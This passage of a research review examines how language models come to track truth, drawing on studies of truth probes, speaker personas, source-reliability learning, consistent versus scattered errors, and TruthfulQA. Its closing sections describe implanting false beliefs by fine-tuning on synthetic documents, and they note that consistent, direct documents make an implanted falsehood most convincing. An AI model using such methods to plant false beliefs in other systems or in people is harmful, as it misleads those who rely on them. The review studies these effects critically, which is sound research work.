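| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

As the theory predicts, no truth signal appears until the model has learned some facts. The signal then grows along with the model's factual knowledge, without the long gap seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. That seems plausible, since a model could start checking statements about capitals while it was still learning who worked where. But we would also expect both measures to rise gradually if the truth signal simply improved along with everything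 else, so the pattern is weak evidence for this theory.

The researchers did not find the circuit itself in Pythia. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that layer normalization created it. They present their circuit as one way a truth signal can arise, and probably not the only one.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that large models reach a stable second phase. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested many intermediate versions of OLMo3, a family of models whose developers release these versions and the training data. Each prompt contained labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false. The model then had to label claims that were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true will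 do badly on these. Performance rose and fell during training, sometimes abruptly, rather than improving steadily.

The abruptness is clearest in another test, in which Wen and colleagues gave the model sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. They suggest that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which the model uses.

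These tests measured only the model's answers, so a truth signal could have been present in its activations all along while the model alternated between using and ignoring it. Even so, it would be wrong to infer from the small models that a large model acquires the signal once and then relies on it.

### What false sentences do to a pretrained model

If a model has learned that falsehoods occur together, reading false sentences should make it less confident in the correct answer that follows. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with CounterFact statements about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

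They then tried to reverse the effect by steering. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. At layer 11, they added three times the difference-of-means direction to every token's activation. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model's predictions depend on something along this direction. But pushing activations towards "true" might raise that probability after any context by making the model more confident in whatever it has memorized, so the direction need not represent a judgment about the earlier sentences.

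The false sentences may also have had an effect simply because they added text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a counterfactual statement before a question cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. But accuracy also fell substantially in every model when the added statement was factual, and it fell even when the added text was the model's own earlier response, so extra text evidently disrupts answers whether or not it is false. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing false sentences with true ones instead of with no sentences. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain their result, since counterfactual statements also did more damage than factual ones in the 2026 study.

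A more serious rival explanation is that the model treats the false sentences as examples of a task. After two sentences that give people the wrong languages, it might predict that the next one will too. Large models can pick up rules that contradict what they have memorized. When Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 models film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, the larger models often followed the swap. A general ability to continue patterns could therefore produce the 4.55-fold drop, even if falsehoods did not cluster in the training text. The model would still have to detect that the sentences were false, or at least that they did not match what it had memorized. So the experiment is better evidence that the model compares sentences with what it has memorized than that truth co-occurrence taught it to do so.

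### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The hypothesis is about how people write, so the most direct test is to look at documents. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a dataset in which annotators marked whether the events mentioned in each document happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions, from 2,913 documents, of events that annotators had marked as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. Of these mentions, 2.09% were in the second group, labeled "certain-false". If certain-false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, and a statistical test showed that this difference was extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

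*MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the label "certain-false" for events that are certain not to happen or have happened, not for false statements. Annotators had to judge each event from the text alone. In one example, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the text says that it did not happen, even though the sentence may be true. Conversely, if a document invented a battle, annotators would mark the battle as certain to have happened.

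Mentions of things that didn't happen therefore cluster in this dataset. A truthful account of a failed rescue would contain several. The annotation rules also add some clustering. Li and colleagues told annotators that if an event did not happen, they should give the same label to the events recorded as its preconditions, so one such label can produce others in the same document.

The documents are also poorly suited to finding authors who make one mistake after another. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but the collection in *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) consists of Wikipedia articles, which many people edit, correcting each other's mistakes.

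Even if the reported clustering is accurate, it is weak. Finding one certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same document is certain-false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the artificial data one wrong answer makes it certain that the sequence is a false one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, knowing one mention's label reduces uncertainty about another's by about 0.0003 bits. With perfect co-occurrence at the same rate of falsehood, the reduction would be about 0.15 bits, several hundred times as much. A long document contains many mentions, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may well exploit a small gain, but none of the experiments tested co-occurrence this weak.

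So the dataset provides, at best, indirect evidence for the hypothesis that errors occur together. The hypothesis is still plausible, because readers of conspiracy websites or careless student essays will have seen errors come in groups. To test it properly, fact-checkers would have to compare each claim in a sample of ordinary documents with outside evidence. Their results would also show how strongly errors co-occur, and the gain from detecting falsehood depends on that.

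### What the circuit treats as true

In the artificial data, a false answer is also an improbable one. The model's memory predicts "Paris", so any other answer is a surprise. The circuit could equally well be called a surprise detector, because these experiments can't distinguish surprise from falsehood. Marks and Tegmark's control probes for likely text showed that the signals for truth and likelihood differ in large models.

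On its own, the circuit would fail on negated sentences. In "The capital of France is not Paris", the answer matches memory, so the circuit would cancel the pair and treat the sentence as true. The early probes made the same mistake, as does the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues described. Large models may first check whether an answer matches memory, then combine the result with whether the sentence contains "not". That order would fit the finding that the directions for affirmative and negated statements become aligned in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues' data contain no negations, so their experiments can't show how a model would learn the second step.

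The experiments also do not show how a truth signal could carry over from one subject to another, as researchers have found in large models. The artificial data have only one kind of fact, and each CounterFact model learned a single relation, such as where people work. Ravfogel and colleagues leave transfer between relations to future work. There is some reason to expect it, because the circuit turns a mismatch into a longer activation, and the length does not depend on what the mismatch was about. If a model stored all its facts this way, one probe might detect mismatches about capitals, languages and employers. But a model has no memorized answer for most sums or comparisons of two numbers, so it would have to calculate one before it could detect a mismatch.

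Finally, the circuit marks agreement with the most frequent answer, which is all that "true" means here. If the researchers had paired France with Rome from the start, the same training would have produced the same circuit, but it would have marked "Rome" as true and "Paris" as false.

The correct answer can be the most frequent one without being the majority, because the errors are scattered. With 512 possible answers and ρ = 0.1, the correct answer would follow its subject only about 10% of the time, but each wrong answer would follow it less than 0.2% of the time. The setup excludes coherent errors, where the wrong answers follow a rule of their own. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models show no preference for the correct answer when errors are coherent.

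## How a model infers truthfulness from who is speaking

The circuit that Ravfogel and colleagues found compares each answer with a memorized one, so it doesn't explain how a model could connect truth about capitals with truth about vaccines. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model makes this connection by modeling the people and organizations who write the text. People who are right about many subjects may also write alike, so a model that recognizes this kind of writer has some evidence about whether claims it has never seen are true.

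### From persona to speaker to text

Joshi and colleagues count a statement as true if most experts in its field agree with it. In their account, a persona, such as "careful news organizations", produces speakers, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, and each speaker's beliefs and style produce the training text. The model is trained only on the text, so it has to infer the persona from it.

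The hypothesis is that models infer the speaker's persona from the preceding text, represent it in their activations and continue the text as that persona would. It also holds that they can do this only if truthful speakers have something in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The truth co-occurrence account covers the case in which earlier claims are the only clue to the persona.

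An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose half of all speakers are truthful and get 90% of their claims right, while the other half get 20% right. A claim from an unknown speaker is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Suppose also that 80% of truthful speakers write formally, and 20% of the rest do. After a formal opening, the odds that the speaker is truthful are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and the next claim is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the speaker then says something the model recognizes as false, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.8, or 1 to 2, and the probability that the next claim is right falls to about 0.43.

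None of these steps uses knowledge of what the next claim is about, so the inference can carry over from one subject to another.

### Evidence from Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues looked for such an inference in Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They had Alpaca answer TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, and a second model judged whether each answer was truthful. The researchers then trained probes to predict these judgments from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer.

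The best probe had a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of the probe's "truthful" predictions that are right with the share of truthful answers it finds, and the weighted version averages this over both labels. If 39% of the answers are truthful, which was Alpaca's rate on the test questions in a later experiment, random guesses in the same proportions would score about 52%. The score was at chance for activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question, and rose as the model read more of the question. The probe also beat chance within five of the six largest topics, so it was not just detecting which topics Alpaca knew well.

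Because the model had not yet answered, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it. But it may instead detect the model's confidence. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained similar probes on trivia questions in six models. The probes predicted whether a model would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not mathematical word problems. Models that sometimes answered "I don't know" tended to do so on questions with low probe scores. The probes worked on trivia even though few trivia questions have a popular wrong answer, so a model has little reason to infer an untruthful speaker from them.

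Confidence can't be the whole explanation if a model is sure of a popular misconception. To separate the confidence and persona accounts, researchers could rewrite each question once in the style of a news report and once in the style of a conspiracy forum. If the persona account is right, the probe's output should change even though the facts stay the same. Such probes may also work less well on current models that reason at length before answering. In one test of a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network.

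Joshi and colleagues' second experiment tested whether a persona controls what the model says. They fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the rest. Knowing that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help a model answer a question about the weather, so any improvement should come from something more general than the facts it was trained on. They also fine-tuned a copy on untruthful answers. To see whether practice at answering questions was enough to improve truthfulness, they fine-tuned two more copies on ordinary questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and MS MARCO (web searches). The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column shows results on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions from the BIG-bench collection.

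| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BIG-bench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The changes on TruthfulQA were large, and neither control produced an improvement. Truthfulness also rose on entire categories that the researchers left out of training, such as superstitions and conspiracies. Training on a quarter of the questions worked as well as training on all of them, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has.

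However, the model could have simply learned to deny things. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well an answer's wording predicts whether it is true in a newer version of the benchmark. Without seeing the question, a classifier using six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. A model that had only learned to deny things would therefore improve on TruthfulQA, including the omitted categories, after few examples. The TriviaQA and MS MARCO controls don't address this, because they don't train the model to deny false assumptions.

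BIG-bench was the check against such shortcuts. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score there by only about five percentage points, and each score is uncertain by more than ten points. The drop after untruthful fine-tuning was much clearer. So there is good evidence that training on some misconceptions makes a model repeat others, but weak evidence that truthful training generalizes outside TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues have released 476 pairs of answers in which their six features barely distinguish true from false, and repeating the fine-tuning on those pairs would be a fairer test.

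### Speakers who disagree about arithmetic

Neither experiment shows where a persona would come from, because the researchers did not control Alpaca's original training text. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on equations from invented speakers. Each equation names its speaker and uses an invented operator with two possible readings. For example, if the readings are addition and subtraction, "3 op 2" could equal 5 or 1. For each operator, the researchers picked one reading at random and called it true. A truthful speaker used the true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful speaker at most 20%.

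In the main experiment, speakers A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The experiment tested what the model would predict when one of the last four used the fourth operator. In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The table shows the first version and an invented example of the second, with T for the true reading, F for the false one and a question mark for what the model has to predict.

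| Speaker | With a truthful group | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | T T T T | T T F F |
| B | T T T T | F T T F |
| C | F F F F | F F T T |
| G | T T T ? | T T T ? |

When there is a truthful group, G matches A and B on all three operators, so we would expect G to read the fourth as they do. The trained model predicted the true reading for G and the false one for D, who had been untruthful about the first three.

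Without the group, G matches A on two operators, B on two and C on one. A and B both misread the fourth operator, so predicting G's reading from the speakers most like G now gives the false one. Similarly, the model in the experiment predicted that G, the most truthful speaker, would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the training speaker most like G was wrong about it.

The model had seen the true reading of every operator in both versions. In the second, though, nothing linked those readings to one another, because the researchers had picked four readings at random to call "true" and no speaker in the training data used all four. The same would happen with ordinary text if doctors were right only about medicine, historians were right only about history, and the two groups had nothing else in common. The text would contain every truth, but a model could not learn from it what it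 is to be truthful in general.

In a related experiment with 8 to 20 operators, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, then tested them on operators excluded from the probes' training. The probes performed better, and varied less from run to run, when the data contained a truthful group.

The researchers also asked whether the model identifies the speaker and then computes one answer, or computes both the true and false answers and selects one. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false answer. For all four test speakers, the first probe was correct more than 91% of the time and the second more than 79%, while control probes for unrelated answers stayed below 50%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then selects one. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning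 for truthfulness would only have to change which answer the model selects.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both answers would have to be readable at the last layer even if the model never made a separate choice between them. No speaker was perfectly reliable, so a model that predicts well must give both answers some probability, and it forms that prediction at the last layer. Probes at earlier layers would be more informative.

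### Learning which sources to believe

In the arithmetic data, a token names the speaker, but ordinary training text rarely has such reliable labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. A model could use any such clue to predict what a source will say next, or to learn more from some sources than from others.

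Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the second possibility with Pythia-2.8B. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag representing the source. In the first stage of training, the model read definitions along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions with one tag and never fitted those with the other. If "qwerty" was the reliable tag, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

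In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source.

The effect was small, became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and grew with model size. It could also override the evidence about a particular claim. When the researchers made the tags reliable 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than correct definitions with the distrusted one.

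When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Trust in the reliable tag alone doesn't account for this result, and the researchers could not explain it. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes such results as inference, with the source's reliability as the hypothesis that explains the data.

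Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. Training on a text moves the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved them in a direction more like the one that would improve answers to questions about it than learning a definition with the unreliable tag did. The model could therefore memorize both definitions equally well while only one changed its answers.

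They also checked whether the model retrieves the source when it answers. In the standard setup, a linear probe on the activations for a question could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, even though the source had evidently affected what the model learned. If pretraining works the same way, a false claim learned from a trusted source may look no different from any other fact.

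### Why formal text wins

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, replaced the artificial tags with real differences in style. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, for example one written like a newspaper article and one like a novel. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on both, they counted how often it gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version of a fact, where 50% would mean no preference.

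Newspaper style scored 63.9% against novels and 60.7% against social media. Scientific reports had similar advantages and almost tied with newspapers. Correct spelling scored 59.5% against poor spelling. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching their style. In tests of newspapers against social media, larger models had stronger preferences.

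These are moderate effects, and they varied by subject. Against novels, newspapers scored 80.1% on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model comes to favour a style when texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added further biographies from no named source, most of which supported the first group. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people, who had no added biographies. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference.

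With the same method, the preference for newspaper style disappeared when the additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine times out of ten. So the model favored formality only as a proxy for agreement with other text, and further training could replace it with a different proxy. Li and colleagues did not manipulate the original pretraining data, so they can't be sure that the preference first arose in this way.

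Later training on many documents that make the same claim can apparently outweigh what most earlier text supports. After Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on documents that gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, one of the model's answers mentioned 350°F as common advice but still used 450°F.

Current models also weigh sources in the text they are given. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and events. Both versions had the same table format, so they differed only in the claim and the named source. Overall, the models favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, even though a copy adds no evidence. All 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so their preferences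 may not come from text prediction alone.

Models are inconsistent in how they use explicit statements of a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, then has it suggest a wrong answer. On the paper's measure of how often models followed the suggestion, Gemma rose from 1.3% when the stated reliability was 20% to 58.6% when it was 90%, while Qwen3-32B scored similarly in both cases. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its reliability as 0%. A predictor with 0% reliability is always wrong, so the models should have moved away from its answer.

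### When an unreliable source sounds reliable

A source's past reliability is useful evidence about claims that a model cannot check. Style is too, but only while unreliable sources do not copy it. In the invented example above, a formal opening raised the probability of a true claim from 0.55 to 0.76. If untruthful speakers began to write formally as often as truthful ones, the opening would carry no information and the probability should return to 0.55. A model trained on older text would still use 0.76, even for the imitators, who are right only 20% of the time. Newer text could correct this, as it did for Li and colleagues, but only if the model trained on enough documents that contradicted the imitators.

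Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes fooled language models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each real discharge note, while the social media material was common health myths from Reddit.

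The comparison does not isolate the effect of style, because the claims also differed. Well-known myths have often been debunked in print, so a model may have recognized them whatever their source. Testing the same false claim in both kinds of text would show how much the hospital format contributes. The notes are still a hard case for any model that judges a claim by its speaker. A doctor wrote nearly all of each note, so both the style and the genuine details before the added recommendation suggest a truthful speaker. A model would need medical knowledge to detect that the recommendation is false.

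## What happens when the falsehoods in the text are consistent

Ravfogel and colleagues picked the false answers in their artificial data at random, so no single wrong answer came up as often as the right one. People's mistakes are often more consistent. If half of a text follows the right rule and half follows one wrong rule, the two halves are equally consistent, so we would expect a model trained on it to favour neither rule.

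Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested the effect of consistent errors by training small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) from scratch on worked mathematics problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. With scattered errors, one step went wrong in an unpredictable way, giving perhaps 2x + 11. With coherent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type broke the same rule. If they always turned a(b + c) into ab + c, the wrong answer here would be 2x + 5.

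### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

A simple test of the trained model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. This works for coherent errors, where there is only one wrong solution. For scattered errors it overstates the model's accuracy, because the probability of error is split among several wrong solutions and the test includes only one.

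Krestnikov's measure instead compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

A model that has no preference for truth and copies the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the wrong ones. The table shows the value each measure would have for this model if a problem had nine possible scattered errors.

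| | Scattered errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each wrong solution | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| Correct solution's share against one error | 90% | 50% |
| Correct solution's share against all errors | 50% | 50% |

This model would choose the correct solution over any one scattered error every time, and so would seem to have a strong preference for truth. But the correct solution's share is 50% when it is compared with all the errors together, as it should be for a model that only copies frequencies.

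### Scattered errors and one false rule

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against scattered errors and 48.8% against errors that followed a consistent false rule. Comparing the correct solution with one scattered error at a time would have given 77.6% instead of 59.0%. Krestnikov got almost the same results, 59.4% and 50.1%, from a second collection in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. So in these models, the correct solution had a modest advantage over scattered errors and none over consistent ones.

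Smaller models had lower shares against scattered errors in the first collection, down to 18.6% with 3.5 million parameters. A model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, which lowers the share whatever it prefers, so these low shares don't mean that the smaller models preferred falsehoods. To estimate the size of this effect, Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, so the share should have been 100%. On one set of problems, it was 99.7% with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% with 3.5 million.

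Even the 59% could be partly due to how the share is calculated. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5, the listed errors 0.4, and wrong solutions that the generator could never produce 0.1. The share leaves out the last group, so it would be 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, even though the model gives the correct solution no more probability than its frequency in the training text. Krestnikov acknowledges that results from models trained only on correct solutions can't rule out this general kind of bias in models trained on contradictions.

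The result was in the same direction when the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions rather than being scored on listed answers. Those trained with scattered errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. But this test also puts scattered errors at a disadvantage, because the model writes the most probable continuation and each scattered error has only a small share of the probability.

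Scattered and coherent errors differ most in their effects when the truth is in the minority. With four scattered errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give the truth a 20% share. In 86-million-parameter models, its share was 36%, or 31% when Krestnikov kept only problems whose correct and wrong solutions were equally long. Coherent errors gave the truth no such advantage. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

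The models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of the pairs and the true one in 28%. The 28% probably reflects the imprecision of these models, which had only 3.5 million parameters, rather than resistance to the false rule. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would give the false solution the higher probability in every pair.

### When the model can predict the error

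A coherent rule is simpler than scattered errors, and it also lets the model predict which wrong answer will appear. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov used multiplication problems whose wrong answers came from adding a number to the product. In one version, the number was random. In another, it came from a fixed table with ten entries, one for each possible last digit of one of the factors. For example, if a last digit of 2 always added 6, the answer given for 12 × 7 would be 90 instead of 84. A model could learn this pattern, although it is more complicated than a single rule.

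The table gives the correct answer's share, in percent, for larger models. The last row again comes from models trained without errors.

| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Determined by one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| None | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

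The models learned the error less well when it depended on two or three digits, and the share was then between 47% and 50%. They never learned the error that depended on all the digits, and the share was back above 50%, much as it was for random errors. The advantage of truth therefore seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error.

The 474-million-parameter model still favored the correct answer over the wrong answer picked by the digit rule, giving it about 65% of the probability when only those two are compared. The 43% therefore doesn't show that the models came to believe the false system. By a rough calculation, that model gave the correct answer about 43%, the digit rule's wrong answer about 24%, and other listed wrong answers about 33%. Copying the frequencies in the text exactly would give 50%, 50% and 0%. The model may have given the false system more weight than its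 frequency warranted while often picking the wrong entry from the table, or it may have been less certain of its arithmetic. The results that Krestnikov saved can't distinguish these explanations.

### From compression to predictability

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space, and a single rule takes less space than a list of unrelated mistakes. On this view, training favours truth only because truth usually has the shorter description, so the advantage of truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

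The first version of the paper reported that as the number of competing false rules rose from one to ten, the models' accuracy in choosing between the correct solution and one wrong solution rose from 46.6% to 88.3%. But more rules mean more possible wrong solutions for each problem. When Krestnikov counted all of them, the correct solution's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. A second test varied how many numbers a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share stayed between 51% and 56% and was highest for the simplest rule.

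Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, along with two others. One was that models prefer coherent errors to the truth, a result that arose because the false solutions were shorter. The other was that truth has an advantage over scattered errors at every model size.

The simplest rule in the second test is an exception to the main finding. Although it was a single false rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. Nobody knows why models favored the correct answer over this rule but not over others, so we can't conclude that models never filter out a consistent falsehood.

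A consistent false rule might also lose to the truth if it conflicts with something else in the text. When Krestnikov added checks to the problems, linking the false rules to other areas of mathematics, the smallest models favored the truth in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. The 86-million-parameter models favored it in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. We would expect this if text on other topics can break a tie between two consistent groups, as in the earlier tide-table example. However, Krestnikov measured this effect only with pairs, a method that proved misleading elsewhere in the paper.

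All of this comes from a preprint by one author, and there seems to be no independent replication. The largest models had about three billion parameters, and most settings at that scale had only two training runs. The measure works only where a program can list every possible error. The test closest to natural text used Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced the names of people, places and other things. When each name always had the same replacement, models chose the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. When the replacements were random, there were too many possible false paragraphs to list, so the result can't be interpreted.

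### Misconceptions that many people share

In ordinary text, popular misconceptions come closest to being coherent errors. If thousands of people give the same wrong answer to a question, a model can predict that answer from the question alone, and a model that predicts text well will give that answer a high probability.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on cases where the same falsehood recurs in the text. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The models tested included GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tasks. Lin and colleagues note that this is expected if the models learned their false answers from the training text, because larger models imitate that text more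 closely.

These results are old and describe models that did little more than imitate text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that base models can repeat errors from their training text but reports that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Higher scores on the test would be hard to interpret because its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Namjoo and colleagues also found that an answer's wording reveals much about whether it is true. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for false output, points out that a model can appear truthful by withholding useful information.

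Misconceptions are also an imperfect example of consistent falsehood. Lin and colleagues could include a question only if they knew the right answer, and someone had usually published that answer, so the training text contains both the misconception and its correction. The model may already have learned the corrections, which may be why a fairly small amount of further training can make it more truthful about misconceptions, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca. If no text corrected a falsehood, further training would have no correction to bring out, and nobody could put the falsehood in a test.

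Beliefs from the past are an intermediate case, because older texts supported them and later texts refuted them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with a probe trained to separate statements that people of an era believed from statements labelled false for that era. The directions the two probes found were nearly at right angles. This suggests that a model can represent what people once believed separately from what is true, at least when the text contains both the old belief and its replacement. The result is only suggestive, because Ying and colleagues showed that two directions can look unrelated and still pick out much the same difference. According to the paper, the truth probe may also be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

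### Which implanted falsehoods come to look true

Researchers can make falsehoods more consistent by writing the text themselves. Slocum and colleagues did this for 24 false claims, including the one about baking cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they created a set of synthetic documents that described supporting evidence and consequences.

They then used two kinds of probe. The researchers trained the standard probes on unrelated general knowledge, so these tested whether an implanted claim resembled ordinary true statements. The adversarial probes were a harder test because they could use any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. For these, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one.

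| Kind of falsehood | Example | Standard probes | Adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly looked true | All looked true |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly looked true | Three of five looked true |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly looked true | Looked false |
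| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often still looked false | Looked false |

The rows are roughly ordered by how much other text contradicts the claim. No earlier text could report what Indonesia did in January 2025. A few articles might cover a golfer's decision, while the real law of gravity has support throughout the training text. This pattern fits an agreement marker. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted how fully it later adopted the claim, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures.

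The adversarial results are weak evidence that the models secretly disbelieved the claims about concrete. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers found that one of the probes responded partly to how normal or hypothetical a statement seemed, so it may have detected a trace of the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true claims to reduce this problem, but they accept that a probe can distinguish a claim without the model disbelieving it.

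### What makes an implanted falsehood convincing

Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct substantially increased the model's belief in the claim, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones made no clear difference. This is a little surprising because Li and colleagues found that models preferred text in a formal style, but in their experiments two sources contradicted each other. Slocum and colleagues' new documents all agreed, so there was less need to choose between them.

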